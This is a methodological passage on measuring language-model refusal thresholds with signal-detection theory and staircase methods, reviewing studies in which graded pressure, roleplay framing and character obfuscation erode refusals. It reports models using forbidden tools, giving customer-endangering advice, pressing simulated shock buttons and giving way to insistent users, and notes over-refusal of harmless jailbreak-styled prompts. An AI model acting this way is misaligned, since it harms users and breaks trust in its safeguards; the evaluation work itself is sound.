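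The five levels form a scale of harm, not pressure. Gondil reports a refusal rate of 0.3% at level 3, the borderline requests, and 57% at level 4, the likely harmful ones. Prediction errors peaked at level 4, where behaviour was most mixed. Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, which Gondil interprets as a sign of sharp transitions. But a request with three wordings, each tried once, can only have a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The design could hardly have found a rate near 50%, so the lack of such rates is weak evidence of how steep the curve is for a single request.

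### Harmless requests at every level

To find out why refusals fail, a tester has to run harmless requests at each level, with the same pressure, framing or obfuscation as the harmful ones. The false alarm rate on plain requests is not enough, because these changes to a request can themselves affect how a model treats harmless content. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that identifies harm from a model's internal activity and that flagged 78% of harmless requests inside a jailbreak template. After its developers added wrapped harmless examples to its training, that rate fell to zero, and the detector still caught every wrapped harmful request.

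*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a design that would suit a graded test. Each harmful request has a benign counterpart, and both appear with and without the same roleplay wrapper, so the paired prompts differ only in the request. Extending this design to ten levels would give a hit rate and a false alarm rate at each level. Including the benign requests doubles the number of queries, but the judge only has to decide whether the model refused them.

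A recent experiment on human vision shows how much such controls can change a threshold. *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* (Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 people who looked for faint grey circles on a checkerboard. In an ordinary staircase, the circles were present on every trial and their contrast depended only on whether the person reported them. The new staircase used blocks of ten trials, five with circles and five without. It adjusted the contrast after each block based on the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct "no" answers, with a target of 70%. Each person then did 100 trials at the estimated contrast, half of them without circles. Accuracy was 71% with the new staircase, and about 84% with the ordinary staircase and with two versions of the method of constant stimuli.

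Tarasi and colleagues attribute the gap to people's caution about saying yes. People missed circles they could have reported, and the ordinary staircase raised the contrast in response. But part of the gap comes from the choice of target. The ordinary staircase aims at about 70% hits, not 70% accuracy, and someone with 70% hits and 8% false alarms is right 81% of the time when half the trials are empty. When the researchers ran the block procedure on hits alone, later accuracy was 79.5%, close to that figure. So the ordinary staircase roughly met its target, but the contrast it found depended on people's caution as well as their eyesight.

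Likewise, a procedure that tests refusals with only harmful requests can correctly find the level at which a model complies half the time, which a developer needs to forecast failures, but it can't show whether the model has stopped recognising harm. Adding harmless trials helps only if they enter the rule that chooses the next level or the definition of the threshold. One of the constant-stimuli versions devoted half its trials to empty checkerboards but treated them only as the lowest point on the fitted curve, and accuracy was still 84%.

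Accuracy depends on the criterion as well as on sensitivity, so it is not the ideal target. An observer with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has a $d'$ of 1.05, while one with 45% and 5% has a $d'$ of 1.52, yet both are right 70% of the time. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, avoid this problem by estimating the intensity at which $d'$ equals 1 together with the criterion. For refusals, the equivalent would be the level at which $d'$ has fallen to 1. A tester could report this threshold for telling requests apart beside the threshold for safety failures.

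### When the two curves differ in spread

The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that if either assumption fails, $d'$ changes when the bar moves, even if the overlap between the curves stays the same. Equal width is the more doubtful assumption, because harmful requests run from blatant to subtle and could well vary more than harmless ones.

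Suppose that the harmful curve is 1.67 times as wide as the harmless one, with its centre three harmless standard deviations higher. Raising the bar and changing nothing else gives:

| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 2.14 |
| 79% | 5% | 2.46 |
| 66% | 1% | 2.73 |

A tester would conclude that the model got better at recognising harm as its refusals failed. If the curve for harmful requests were the narrower one, the same movement of the bar would make the model seem to get worse at recognising harm.

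Spreads as unequal as those in the table above, where the ratio of the narrower to the wider is 0.6, have been measured in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials in which three small open models answered trivia questions, and compared their confidence in right and wrong answers. The ratio was between 0.52 and 0.84, though it may not carry over to refusals. Cacioli also found that the temperature setting changed both sensitivity and criterion, which is a reason to keep it fixed throughout a test.

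If the tester knows the ratio $s$ of the harmless spread to the harmful one, a corrected measure removes the distortion:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\big(z(h) - s\,z(f)\big)$$

It equals 2.18 in every row of the table. But the tester can't estimate $s$ from a single pair of refusal rates. The tester needs pairs measured with the bar at several positions, for the same requests at the same level, and can then plot $z(h)$ against $z(f)$ and read $s$ from the slope. Varying the system prompt could move the bar, provided that it changes nothing else. With open-weight models, the probability of a refusal's opening token could serve as a graded rating instead.

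Without such data, the raw rates are the safest guide. If refusals of harmful and harmless requests fall together, the model's threshold for refusing has probably risen. If only refusals of harmful requests fall, the model has probably become worse at telling the two kinds apart. Zhang and colleagues checked their results this way, counting the changed answers within each set of requests, which requires no assumption about bell curves. The comparison should use the same requests at every level. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion calculated from binary labels depends on the mix of examples in the test, so a $c$ of 0.4 on two different sets of requests need not mean that the model was equally strict on both.

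## Graded tests of pressure, framing and obfuscation

A psychometric function plots failure rates against levels, and for refusals the tester has to write those levels. Several groups have run graded tests of models under pressure. Most count something other than refusals, and some measure how soon a model first fails rather than how often it fails at a given level.

### Building a scale and checking its order

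A usable scale has levels in a known order and several wordings at each level, so that no result depends on a single wording. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared prompts at three degrees of strictness, from ones that left the model free in how it answered to ones that demanded an answer. Models tended to refuse more under the loosest prompts when asked to rate how offensive a text was, and Llama2-13B refused 74% of the time under those prompts. The prompts made almost no difference when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. An order that holds for one kind of request may not hold for another, so the tester has to check it on the kind being tested.

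One way to check is by paired comparison. In the 1920s the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how to build a scale for things that no instrument can measure, such as the attitude that a statement about capital punishment expresses. People compare the items two at a time. For a pressure scale, they would read two messages and say which one presses harder. In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, the distance between messages A and B is

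$$s_B - s_A = z(P_{BA})$$

where $P_{BA}$ is the share of comparisons in which people pick B, and $z$ is the same function as in the formula for $d'$. If 84% pick B over A, B lies one unit above A. If 84% also pick C over B, C should lie two units above A, and about 98% should pick C over A. If only 85% do, the messages probably differ in more than one respect, and a single scale doesn't fit them. If everyone picks B over A, the order is settled but the distance is not, because $z$ is infinite at 100%.

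People can only judge how hard a message would press a person, and a model may respond differently. The other check is to run the messages on several reference models and see whether their failure rates put the levels in the same order. The reference models should exclude the model under test, because sorting the levels by its own failures would make its failure curve rise whatever the messages contain.

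If the levels are in the correct order, a test can show that refusals of a request fail at level 5, or that one model keeps refusing the same request up to a higher level than another. Comparing averages also requires knowing how far apart the levels are. Suppose one model's refusals of two requests fail at levels 2 and 8, and another model's at levels 4 and 5. The first model has the higher average threshold, 5 against 4.5. But if each doubling of the level number adds the same amount of pressure, the thresholds become 1 and 3 for the first model and 2 and about 2.3 for the second, and the second model has the higher average. Slopes also depend on this spacing, since a curve looks steep wherever two neighbouring levels are far apart in pressure.

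Occasionally, a pressure scale has natural units. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told models to avoid a particular word and measured pressure as the probability that the model would have used that word without the ban. The breach rate rose almost steadily with this pressure. A logistic curve fitted to 40,000 samples had a slope of 2.76 (95% interval 2.53 to 3.01), although individual prompts varied a great deal around it. The fitted breach rate is about 5% at a pressure of 0 and 45% at a pressure of 1. It would reach 50% only at 1.07, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so the 50% threshold should be recorded as "not reached". The test used a banned word rather than a harmful request, and nobody has an equally natural unit for a user's insistence.

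### Ordering pressure, framing and obfuscation

Pressure is the easiest of the three to grade, because testers can build it from components whose levels have an obvious order. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) graded the pressure on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They defined six kinds of pressure, including time, money and threats to the agent itself, each with five components that vary in intensity. One component of time pressure is the deadline, which ranges from more than six months away to less than an hour. They combined the components into 12 messages of rising intensity and attributed later messages to more senior sources, from an automated notice up to a board member.

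This order comes from the test's design. The 54 human reviewers answered ten questions about the realism and coherence of the scenarios, but none about whether each message pressed harder than the one before. Prompts can depart from the order their designers intended. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) wrote five levels of commercial pressure into the system prompts of a sales assistant. They defined level 2 as mentioning sales targets and level 3 as telling the model to maximise revenue, yet one of their published level 2 prompts already makes revenue the model's sole objective. Comparing the prompts in pairs would probably have caught this.

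Framings often have no natural order. A story, a classroom exercise and a claim to be a professional are categories, and numbering them 1 to 3 would give a meaningless threshold. Running the same pressure scale inside each framing and comparing the results makes more sense. Sehwag and colleagues did this with a forbidden tool, giving it a name that revealed the harm in one framing and an innocuous name in the other. The instructions warned against the tool in both cases. With the innocuous name, the share of scenarios in which OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, while for Gemini 2.0 Flash it barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.6%. A tester can grade some framings, for instance by how much fiction surrounds a request, but would then need to check the order, as with levels of pressure.

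Obfuscation seems the simplest to grade, because a tester can count how much of a text has changed. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced Chinese characters with look-alikes and recorded the share of characters altered. It asked 12 models to label each text as harmful or harmless and compared their answers with those for the unaltered originals. Obfuscation raised the share of harmful texts labelled harmless by 6.1 percentage points and the share of harmless texts labelled harmful by 4.7 points. A change in the models' threshold for calling a text harmful would not by itself raise both error rates, so the models must also have become worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

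The number of alterations turned out to be an incomplete measure of the level of obfuscation. Wang and colleagues altered either the words that carried the harmful meaning or the words around them, and in one set of 157 texts they balanced the number of alterations between the two. Altering the key words did more damage. Two inputs with a tenth of their characters altered can therefore differ in difficulty, so a scale of obfuscation has to specify which words change as well as how many.

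### Results under graded pressure

In PropensityBench the agent had a task and two tools for it, a safe one that always returned an error and one that the agent's instructions forbade. The agent first worked without pressure (level 0), then received the 12 messages one after another in the same conversation, with up to 12 turns after each. The run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out. Sehwag and colleagues ran 979 scenarios with each of the six kinds of pressure on 12 models.

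On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% by the end. The averages hide large differences:

| Model | Failed without pressure | Failed by level 12 | Average level of failure, counting only scenarios with a failure | Level by which half of all scenarios had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 2.5 | 6 or 7 |
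| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 5.8 | Not reached |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.5 | Not reached |

The last column is calculated from the published failure rates and the share of failures at each level. It is the closest these data come to a threshold. Sehwag and colleagues instead report a model's "resilience", the average level at which it failed, which leaves out every scenario where the model did not fail. By that measure o3 and Llama 3.1 70B are equally resilient, though Llama failed five times as often.

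The test doesn't fully show what caused the failures. Because the safe tool never worked, an agent at level 8 had already received seven pressure messages and had often seen several errors. For some models, including GPT-4o, more than 90% of failures came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages contributed. But any reminder to finish the task might have had a similar effect. A tester could check this by replacing the 12 escalating messages with neutral reminders.

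Petrova and Burden tested eight models at all five pressure levels, using a separate conversation for each level. In each of their 32 scenarios, the most profitable product could hurt the customer. One model played the customer and another scored the conversation from 1 (protected the customer) to 10 (fully complied with harmful directives). The average score was 1.08 without commercial pressure, and Petrova and Burden report a 504% increase at the highest level, which would bring the average to about 6.5. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, which show that each model scored 7 or more in only 0% to 41% of cases at that level. For the average to be 6.5, nearly all of the remaining conversations would have to score about 6, including those of Claude Opus 4.5, which they describe as safe throughout. It is credible that pressure raises the scores, but doubtful that it raises them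 by as much as reported.

The top level of the study's scale added an instruction to leave out warnings, so it changed the kind of instruction as well as the intensity. Harmful compliance rose with the severity of the possible harm in five of the eight models and showed no clear relation to it in the other three, so a tester can't assume that refusals hold longer for worse requests.

*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) adapts Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiment, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The model had 12 shock buttons and was supposed to press the next one after each wrong answer by a simulated learner. When the model refused, a scripted experimenter insisted that it continue, up to five times in a run. Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested 11 open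 models in eight versions of the experiment, with 30 runs of each.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that most models reached or approached the final shock, but in the version closest to Milgram's, only three of the 11 models gave it in at least half of their runs (28, 20 and 15 out of 30). Two gave it once, and six never did. In Milgram's own experiment, 65% of participants gave the final shock. The paper contains no significance tests, and its results depend partly on how the software handled badly formatted replies. In the version closest to Milgram's, the two gpt-oss models broke the required format in almost 40% of their replies. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think that most of these replies were refusals. The software discarded them and asked again, which gave the model another chance to comply.

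The 12 buttons also differ from the scales above because a higher button makes the request more harmful, so a model with good judgement should refuse more as the level rises. The experimenter's five demands are the pressure scale in this experiment.

Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, covered far more models with a shorter scale. Sixty models each received nine scenes of four messages, in which a user pressed harder at every turn, following a fixed script whatever the model replied. In four scenes the user wanted a document that the model should decline to write, such as a doctor's note for a sick day the user had not taken. In the others the user insisted on a false fact or wanted praise for a bad plan. The models gave way in 22% of the conversations in the first three scenes and 34% in the other six. Newer models gave way less often. These percentages are weak evidence of how models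 handle typical requests, because Parikh chose the other six scenes from eight candidates, keeping those on which a trial group of models disagreed.

Two people have also posted graded tests on an online forum. The first gave eight models five system prompts, from no pressure up to a threat of shutdown, and asked about places that do not exist. The models invented an answer in 12%, 9%, 35%, 46% and 49% of cases at the five levels. The author calls the jump at the third level a cliff. That level's prompt was the first to explicitly ban saying "I don't know", which is a plausible explanation for the jump. But because only the order of the levels is known, the models may have reacted sharply to a small increase in pressure, or the third prompt may have applied much more pressure than the second. Testing the third prompt without its ban would help to distinguish these possibilities.

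The gaps between levels also varied by subject. The step from the fourth level to the fifth added 2 points for questions about places and 26 for medical, legal and technical questions. Even this difference is uncertain, because the two scoring methods agreed only moderately on the questions about places and hardly better than chance on the others.

For each of seven models, the second forum study fitted a logistic curve to the rate at which the model accepted a false claim as the supposed authority behind it grew. The thresholds range from 0.68 for Llama-4-Scout to 2.11 for Llama-3.3-70B. This is closer to a psychophysical estimate than anything in the larger studies. But the curve has only a threshold and a slope, which fixes the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 100%, and the study reports no margins of error for the thresholds. The difference between the two extremes may well be real, but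 the differences between the middle models, three of which lie at 1.41 or 1.42, are not worth interpreting. Both posts are more useful as pilots for a larger experiment than as sources of figures for particular models.

### Refusing and giving way

Few of these results are about refusals of harmful requests:

| Study | Levels | Conversations | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | No pressure, then 12 levels | One, until the first failure | The agent uses a forbidden tool |
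| Petrova and Burden | 5 | A new one at each level | Sales advice that endangers the customer |
| Pihlakas and Dagohoy | 12 shocks, up to 5 demands | One, until the model outlasts the demands or gives the last shock | The model presses the button |
| Parikh | 4 messages | One, always to the end | The model writes the document, concedes the fact or endorses the plan |

The Milgram-style experiment and Parikh's four document scenes come closest to testing refusals, because the model has to decline an instruction. Using the forbidden tool is also a safety failure, but an agent can avoid it without refusing anything, by trying the safe tool again. The remaining tests, including both forum studies, measure whether a model gives bad advice or abandons a correct answer under pressure.

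In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) found that reducing sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, did not consistently increase refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. They trained three versions of the Qwen3.5 model on examples of sycophancy and used an intervention during training to limit how much of it each model learned. In the largest model, the intervention cut sycophancy by 62.0% relative to ordinary training on the same examples, but refusals rose by only 2.1%. In the smallest model, refusals became less frequent.

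They then added a fixed sentence urging the model to comply. Training on sycophantic examples had weakened refusals under this pressure, and in the largest model the best version of the intervention recovered about 95% of the loss. So a test of whether a model gives way is a poor guide to how often it refuses when nobody presses it, but may give some indication of how well its refusals hold under pressure. The experiment used only one level of pressure, so it can't show whether the threshold moved.

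### First failure and failure at a level

When pressure rises within one conversation and the run stops at the first failure, the result is the level of first failure. That is a cumulative quantity. If $h_j$ is the chance of a failure at level $j$ for a model that has held until then, the chance of at least one failure by level $k$ is

$$P_k = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k}(1 - h_j)$$

Suppose that pressure has no effect and that the model has a 10% chance of failing at each of 12 levels. The chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72%. The cumulative chance of failure rises smoothly with the level and passes 50% at level 7. A tester could mistake this for a threshold, although the model is no more likely to fail at level 12 than at level 1. If the tester divided the same scale into 24 steps and the model still had a 10% chance of failing at each, the cumulative chance would again pass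 50% at the seventh step, which is now less than a third of the way up the scale.

A cumulative curve can never fall, so its rise is no evidence that more pressure causes more failures. The conditional rates $h_j$ are more informative. For two of the PropensityBench models, the published averages imply roughly these rates among the scenarios that had not yet failed:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
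|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 28% | 29% | 26% | 19% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 4% |

Neither row rises steadily, but the stronger messages may still have been at least as effective, because the scenarios that fail easily drop out first. Imagine 100 scenarios, of which 40 have a 50% chance of failing at every level and 60 never fail. At the first level 20 fail, at the second 10 of the remaining 80, and at the third 5 of the remaining 70. The failure rate drops from 20% to 12.5% to about 7%, although each scenario's chance of failing stays the same. With results like these, a tester can't separate the effect of pressure from the loss of the scenarios that fail easily.

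The conversation's history can also affect whether a model refuses. In the Milgram-style experiment, the models could add comments to their choices, and in some versions the software deleted these comments from the conversation, leaving only the record of whether the model had pressed or refused. In the version closest to Milgram's, which kept the comments, DeepSeek-V3 never gave the final shock. When the comments were deleted but the buttons and the experimenter's demands stayed the same, it gave the final shock in 18 of 30 runs. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier actions. They propose testing this with a version that keeps no record of those actions, but they have not run it.

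Conversation history doesn't always weaken a model, and its effect varies too much for a tester to correct for it with a single adjustment. In the first forum study, three correct answers to earlier ordinary questions changed the rate of invented answers by less than one point. When the earlier questions were on the same subject as the test question, invented answers became less common for places and more common for medicine. The effect also varied in Jordan's experiment, where an earlier refusal raised one model's answer rate and lowered another's.

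Starting each trial in a new conversation at the chosen level avoids these problems and gives the psychometric function directly. Each wording can appear equally often at every level, and a request for which the model's refusal fails easily at level 2 still gets its full share of trials at level 10.

Escalation is still worth testing because real users escalate. Each conversation is then one trial, and its length can serve as the level. Parikh's design sends every message whatever the model replies, so the reply at each turn can be scored separately, even though the published score counts a conversation as a failure if the model gives way at any point. Comparing a model's replies at level 6 after escalation with its replies when the conversation starts there would show how much the history contributes. If the purpose is to learn how many turns an attacker needs, the cumulative curve is the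 right one, and methods for analysing time to first failure apply.

### Whether failure rises with every level

The psychometric function assumes that a higher level never makes failure less likely. The evidence mostly supports the view that failure becomes more likely, on average, as pressure increases. Breaches of the word ban increased almost steadily, and Petrova and Burden report that harmful compliance rose across their levels. The dip from 12% to 9% in the first forum study is small enough to be due to chance.

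But a message that looks stronger does not always work better. In the Milgram-style experiment, the experimenter's fifth and last demand was a threat to shut the model down in half of the versions and "You have no other choice, you must go on" in the rest. Most people would probably rank the threat higher. With comments kept and no forced button presses, the 11 models together gave the final shock in 65 of 330 runs without the threat and 61 of 330 with it. This is a weak test because many runs ended before the fifth demand, but it gives no reason to put the threat on a higher level.

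None of these studies answers this question for a single harmful request. That would take many trials of the same request at each level, each in a new conversation, and the pressure studies either spread their trials over many scenarios or escalate within a conversation. Even 50 trials per level can be too few, because a drop from 30% to 20% between neighbouring levels would be well within chance.

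For obfuscation there is a reason to expect the curve to turn down. A model can only give harmful help with a request that it has understood. If $r(x)$ is the chance that the model works out what a request at level $x$ is about, and $q(x)$ is the chance that it then complies, the failure rate is roughly

$$p(x) = r(x)\,q(x)$$

Heavier disguise may raise $q$, because the model no longer recognises the request as one to refuse, but it lowers $r$. With invented numbers:

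| Level of obfuscation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model understands the request | 100% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Model complies if it understands | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Safety failure | 5% | 19% | 40% | 32% | 9% |

In this example, the model almost never refuses the most heavily encoded requests, but it usually produces nothing harmful in response. As the encoding gets heavier, the failure rate rises above 25% and then falls back below it, so two levels of encoding match a 25% threshold. Estimators that assume the rate only rises can therefore give misleading answers.

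A confused reply to an unreadable request needs its own category, separate from refusals and safety failures. Counting it as a refusal hides the failure to read the request and makes the model look safer than it is. The tester can also send harmless requests with the same obfuscation and check whether the answers are correct, which gives an estimate of $r$ at each level. Wang and colleagues also had every model write out the characters it identified, its interpretation of the message and its verdict, so that they could distinguish errors in reading from errors in judgement. They checked that people could still read the altered texts. Two annotators, seeing the altered characters one at a time without context, identified 99.1% of them.

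With such a check, the tester can end the scale at the last level where the model understands nearly all of the harmless requests, and estimate the threshold using only the levels up to that point. If the failure rate starts to fall within that range, its peak and the level where it occurs are more useful than a threshold. Either result can become outdated when the developer releases a model that reads disguised text better. Requests that were once too garbled to work may then succeed, even if the new model is just as likely to refuse requests it recognises as harmful.

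## Staircase methods

Once the levels are ordered, the tester has to decide how many trials to run at each. A staircase, like Békésy's hearing test, uses earlier responses to keep most trials near the threshold.

### How much a trial reveals

Take a logistic curve with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, and suppose that the tester already knows its slope. Statisticians measure what a trial contributes by its information. The variance of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the total information from all trials. At a level where the probability of a safety failure is $p$, one trial carries

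$$I = b^2\,p(1-p)$$

about the threshold. This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where the outcome is hardest to predict. With a slope of 1.2 and a threshold of 6, a trial one level away from the threshold carries 71% as much information as a trial at the threshold. Two levels away it carries 31%, and three levels away 10%.

After $n$ trials at the threshold, the total information is $nb^2/4$, so the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is $2/(b\sqrt{n})$, or 0.26 levels for 40 trials. Trials spread evenly over the 13 levels from 0 to 12 each provide only about a quarter as much information, so the tester needs 3.9 times as many for the same precision, or 156 trials (12 per level).

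Testers can't place trials at the threshold without knowing where it is. If a model always refused below its threshold and always failed above it, repeated halving would find the threshold. The tester would try the middle level, discard the half of the scale that the result ruled out, and repeat, locating the boundary among 13 levels in four queries. But when the curve is gradual, a single chance failure at level 4 makes the search permanently discard every higher level. Treutwein criticises a version of this search adapted for human subjects for lacking a theoretical foundation.

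### The simple up-down rule

A staircase can recover from a misleading answer. Treutwein credits the statistical treatment of the simplest version to Dixon and Mood, who in 1948 studied how sensitive explosives are to a weight dropped from different heights. In a test of refusals, the rule is to raise the level by one step after a refusal and lower it by one step after a safety failure. If the step is $\delta$, the average change at a level with failure probability $p$ is

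$$\delta(1-p) - \delta p = \delta(1-2p)$$

The expected change in level is positive when $p$ is below one half and negative when it is above, so the level drifts towards the point where the model fails half the time and then hovers around it. The rule only requires the response rate to rise over the range tested, as Levitt (1971) notes in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, so it works without a formula for the curve.

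The invented run below uses the earlier worked example, a request with a floor of 2%, a ceiling of 90%, a threshold of 6 and a slope of 1.2. R stands for a refusal and F for a safety failure. The step is two levels until the first failure and one level after that.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
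| Level | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Outcome | R | R | R | F | F | R | F | F | R | R | F | F | R | F | R |

A reversal is a trial at which the staircase changes direction. This run has eight, at levels 8, 6, 7, 5, 7, 5, 6 and 5. The first two depend heavily on where the run began, so the tester drops them and averages the other six, which gives 5.8. The true 50% level is about 6.2, slightly above the halfway threshold because the ceiling is only 90%. An error of this size is ordinary, since even an estimate from 15 trials placed exactly at the threshold would have a standard error of about 0.4 levels.

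The tester could also fit a logistic curve to all 15 answers. If the curve runs from 0 to 100% and its slope is fixed at 1.2, the estimated threshold is 6.0. Levitt reports that in experiments of fewer than 30 trials, averaging the peaks and valleys was more efficient than maximum likelihood if the curve was reasonably symmetric about its 50% point.

On the simple curve from 0 to 100%, a long staircase run with a step of one level places 87% of its trials within one level of the threshold. The average trial then gives about 76% of the maximum information, so 52 staircase trials give about as much information as 40 trials at the threshold or 156 spread evenly. Levitt similarly estimated that the precision of a well-designed staircase is within about 30% of the ideal.

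If the failure rate never reaches 50%, the rule has no 50% point to settle on, so it climbs to the top of the scale and stays near it. Such cases may be common. Dong and colleagues measured how readily 21 models decide to act, and in nine of them the rate of "yes" answers never reached 50%. Such a run should be recorded as "not reached", because an average of its last levels would only reflect where the scale ends.

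### Aiming at lower failure rates

For a safety limit, two changes to the rule make it settle at a lower failure rate. Levitt's transformed rules raise the level only after $k$ refusals in a row, and lower it after any failure. At a level with failure probability $p$, the chance of $k$ refusals in a row is $(1-p)^k$. Moves up and down balance when that chance is one half, so the target failure rate is

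$$p = 1 - 0.5^{1/k}$$

Brown (1996), in *Additional rules for the transformed up-down method in psychophysics*, also calculated how many trials such rules use for each change of level. With the rules here, every failure causes one move down, and half of all moves at the target are down, so a move takes $0.5/p$ trials on average.

| Refusals in a row needed to raise the level | Target failure rate | Level in the worked example | Trials per change of level |
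|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 29% | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 21% | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11% | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 14 | 5% | 3.2 | 10 |

The run above took 15 trials to reach eight reversals. At the 5% target, eight reversals would take at least about 80 trials. A 1% target would require 69 refusals in a row to raise the level, and each change of level, up or down, would take about 50 trials on average.

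Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, changes the size of the steps instead. The level still moves after every answer, by $u$ upwards after a refusal and by $d$ downwards after a failure. The average change is zero when

$$u(1-p) = d\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{u}{d} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a 5% target, the upward step must be one nineteenth of the downward step. Kaernbach objects that the transformed rules ignore some of the answers. If a rule requires three refusals in a row before raising the level, two refusals followed by a failure lower the level just as much as an immediate failure does. The weighted rule raises the level after each refusal, so those two refusals count. In Kaernbach's simulations, it needed about 10% fewer trials than a two-in-a-row rule.

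Steps of one nineteenth don't work on a scale of written messages, which has only whole levels. If the upward step is one level, the downward step is 19, more than the entire scale. Kaernbach mentions an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by randomizing the steps. Applied to refusals, this method lowers the level by one after each failure, but raises it by one after a refusal only with probability 1/19. The target is still 5%, and Kaernbach expects the added randomness to reduce efficiency slightly.

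With rules like this one, the tester shouldn't just average the levels. In the worked example, the failure rate reaches 5% at level 3.2. In a long run, the random version spends 90% of its trials on levels 1 to 4, and their average is only 2.5. The curve is much flatter below its 5% point than above it, so the staircase moves further down than up. Fitting a curve to the answers avoids this error if the curve allows for the floor. The floor also has to be clearly below the target, or the staircase drifts to the bottom of the scale. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes a related problem in human experiments with two possible answers, where the simple rule settles at 50% correct, the rate expected from guessing.

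No staircase makes a low target cheap. Treutwein gives the variance of an ideal procedure that places its trials around the target without assuming a formula for the curve. For a target rate $t$ it is

$$\frac{t(1-t)}{n\,s^2}$$

where $s$ is the steepness of the curve at the target, in probability per level. In the worked example, 40 trials give a standard error of 0.3 levels at the halfway threshold but a whole level at the 5% point. Bringing the second figure down to 0.3 would take about 440 trials.

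### Where to start, how far to step and when to stop

Cornsweet (1962), in *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics*, lists four things the experimenter must decide before the run: the starting level, the step size, when to change the step size, and when to stop.

Starting near the threshold saves trials. The threshold from an earlier version of the model is a reasonable first guess, and a few trials on the new version will correct it if it is wrong. The starting level matters more when the target failure rate is low. Under the 14-in-a-row rule, a run that begins at level 0 needs at least 42 refusals to reach level 3. A tester can avoid most of those trials by using the simple rule until the first failure and then switching to the 14-in-a-row rule.

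If the steps are too large, the staircase jumps back and forth across the threshold and can't show small differences between models. Steps that are too small produce long runs of identical, predictable answers. Cornsweet recommends a step that gives no more than two to four identical answers before a reversal. Treutwein cites a result from Dixon and Mood that the best step is between 0.5 and 2.4 standard deviations of the underlying bell curve. For a slope of 1.2, that is 0.7 to 3.4 levels, so steps of one or two levels are both acceptable.

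Another possibility is to shrink the steps as the run goes on. In a method that Robbins and Monro published in 1951, the next level after trial $n$ is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{c}{n}(z_n - t)$$

where $z_n$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a refusal, $t$ is the target rate and $c$ sets the size of the first step. The levels converge on the target for any $t$ between 0 and 1 that the curve passes through, as long as the curve keeps rising. Levitt warns against a timid first step. One twice the best size costs 25% of the efficiency, but one half the best size costs nearly all of it, because the steps become tiny before the staircase has reached the threshold. The method suits scales with fine gradations, such as the share of characters altered in a long text. On a scale of 13 written messages, the step can't shrink below one level, and halving it once or twice near the start is the practical substitute.

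Levitt recommends running a staircase for at least six or eight reversals, and Cornsweet found that 20 to 25 trials usually gave a fairly reliable threshold when the steps were large at first and small later. A staircase stuck at one end of the scale may produce very few reversals, so the tester should also set a limit on trials. *Effect of an auditory static distractor* (2025), a hearing experiment, ended each staircase after 12 reversals or 60 trials. The researchers halved the step after the third and fifth reversals and averaged the last four reversals. They excluded three staircases from one participant, whose repeated errors at low speeds would have taken the next speed below zero. The same problem arises in a refusal test when a model fails at level 0. The tester can repeat level 0 and, if the failures continue, record the threshold as below the scale.

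### Slopes, waiting times and curves that fall

A staircase that concentrates its trials near the threshold measures the slope poorly. For a logistic curve, a trial's information about the slope is $(x-a)^2\,p(1-p)$, and this is zero at the threshold, $x=a$. With a slope of 1.2, the most informative trials are about two levels above or below the threshold.

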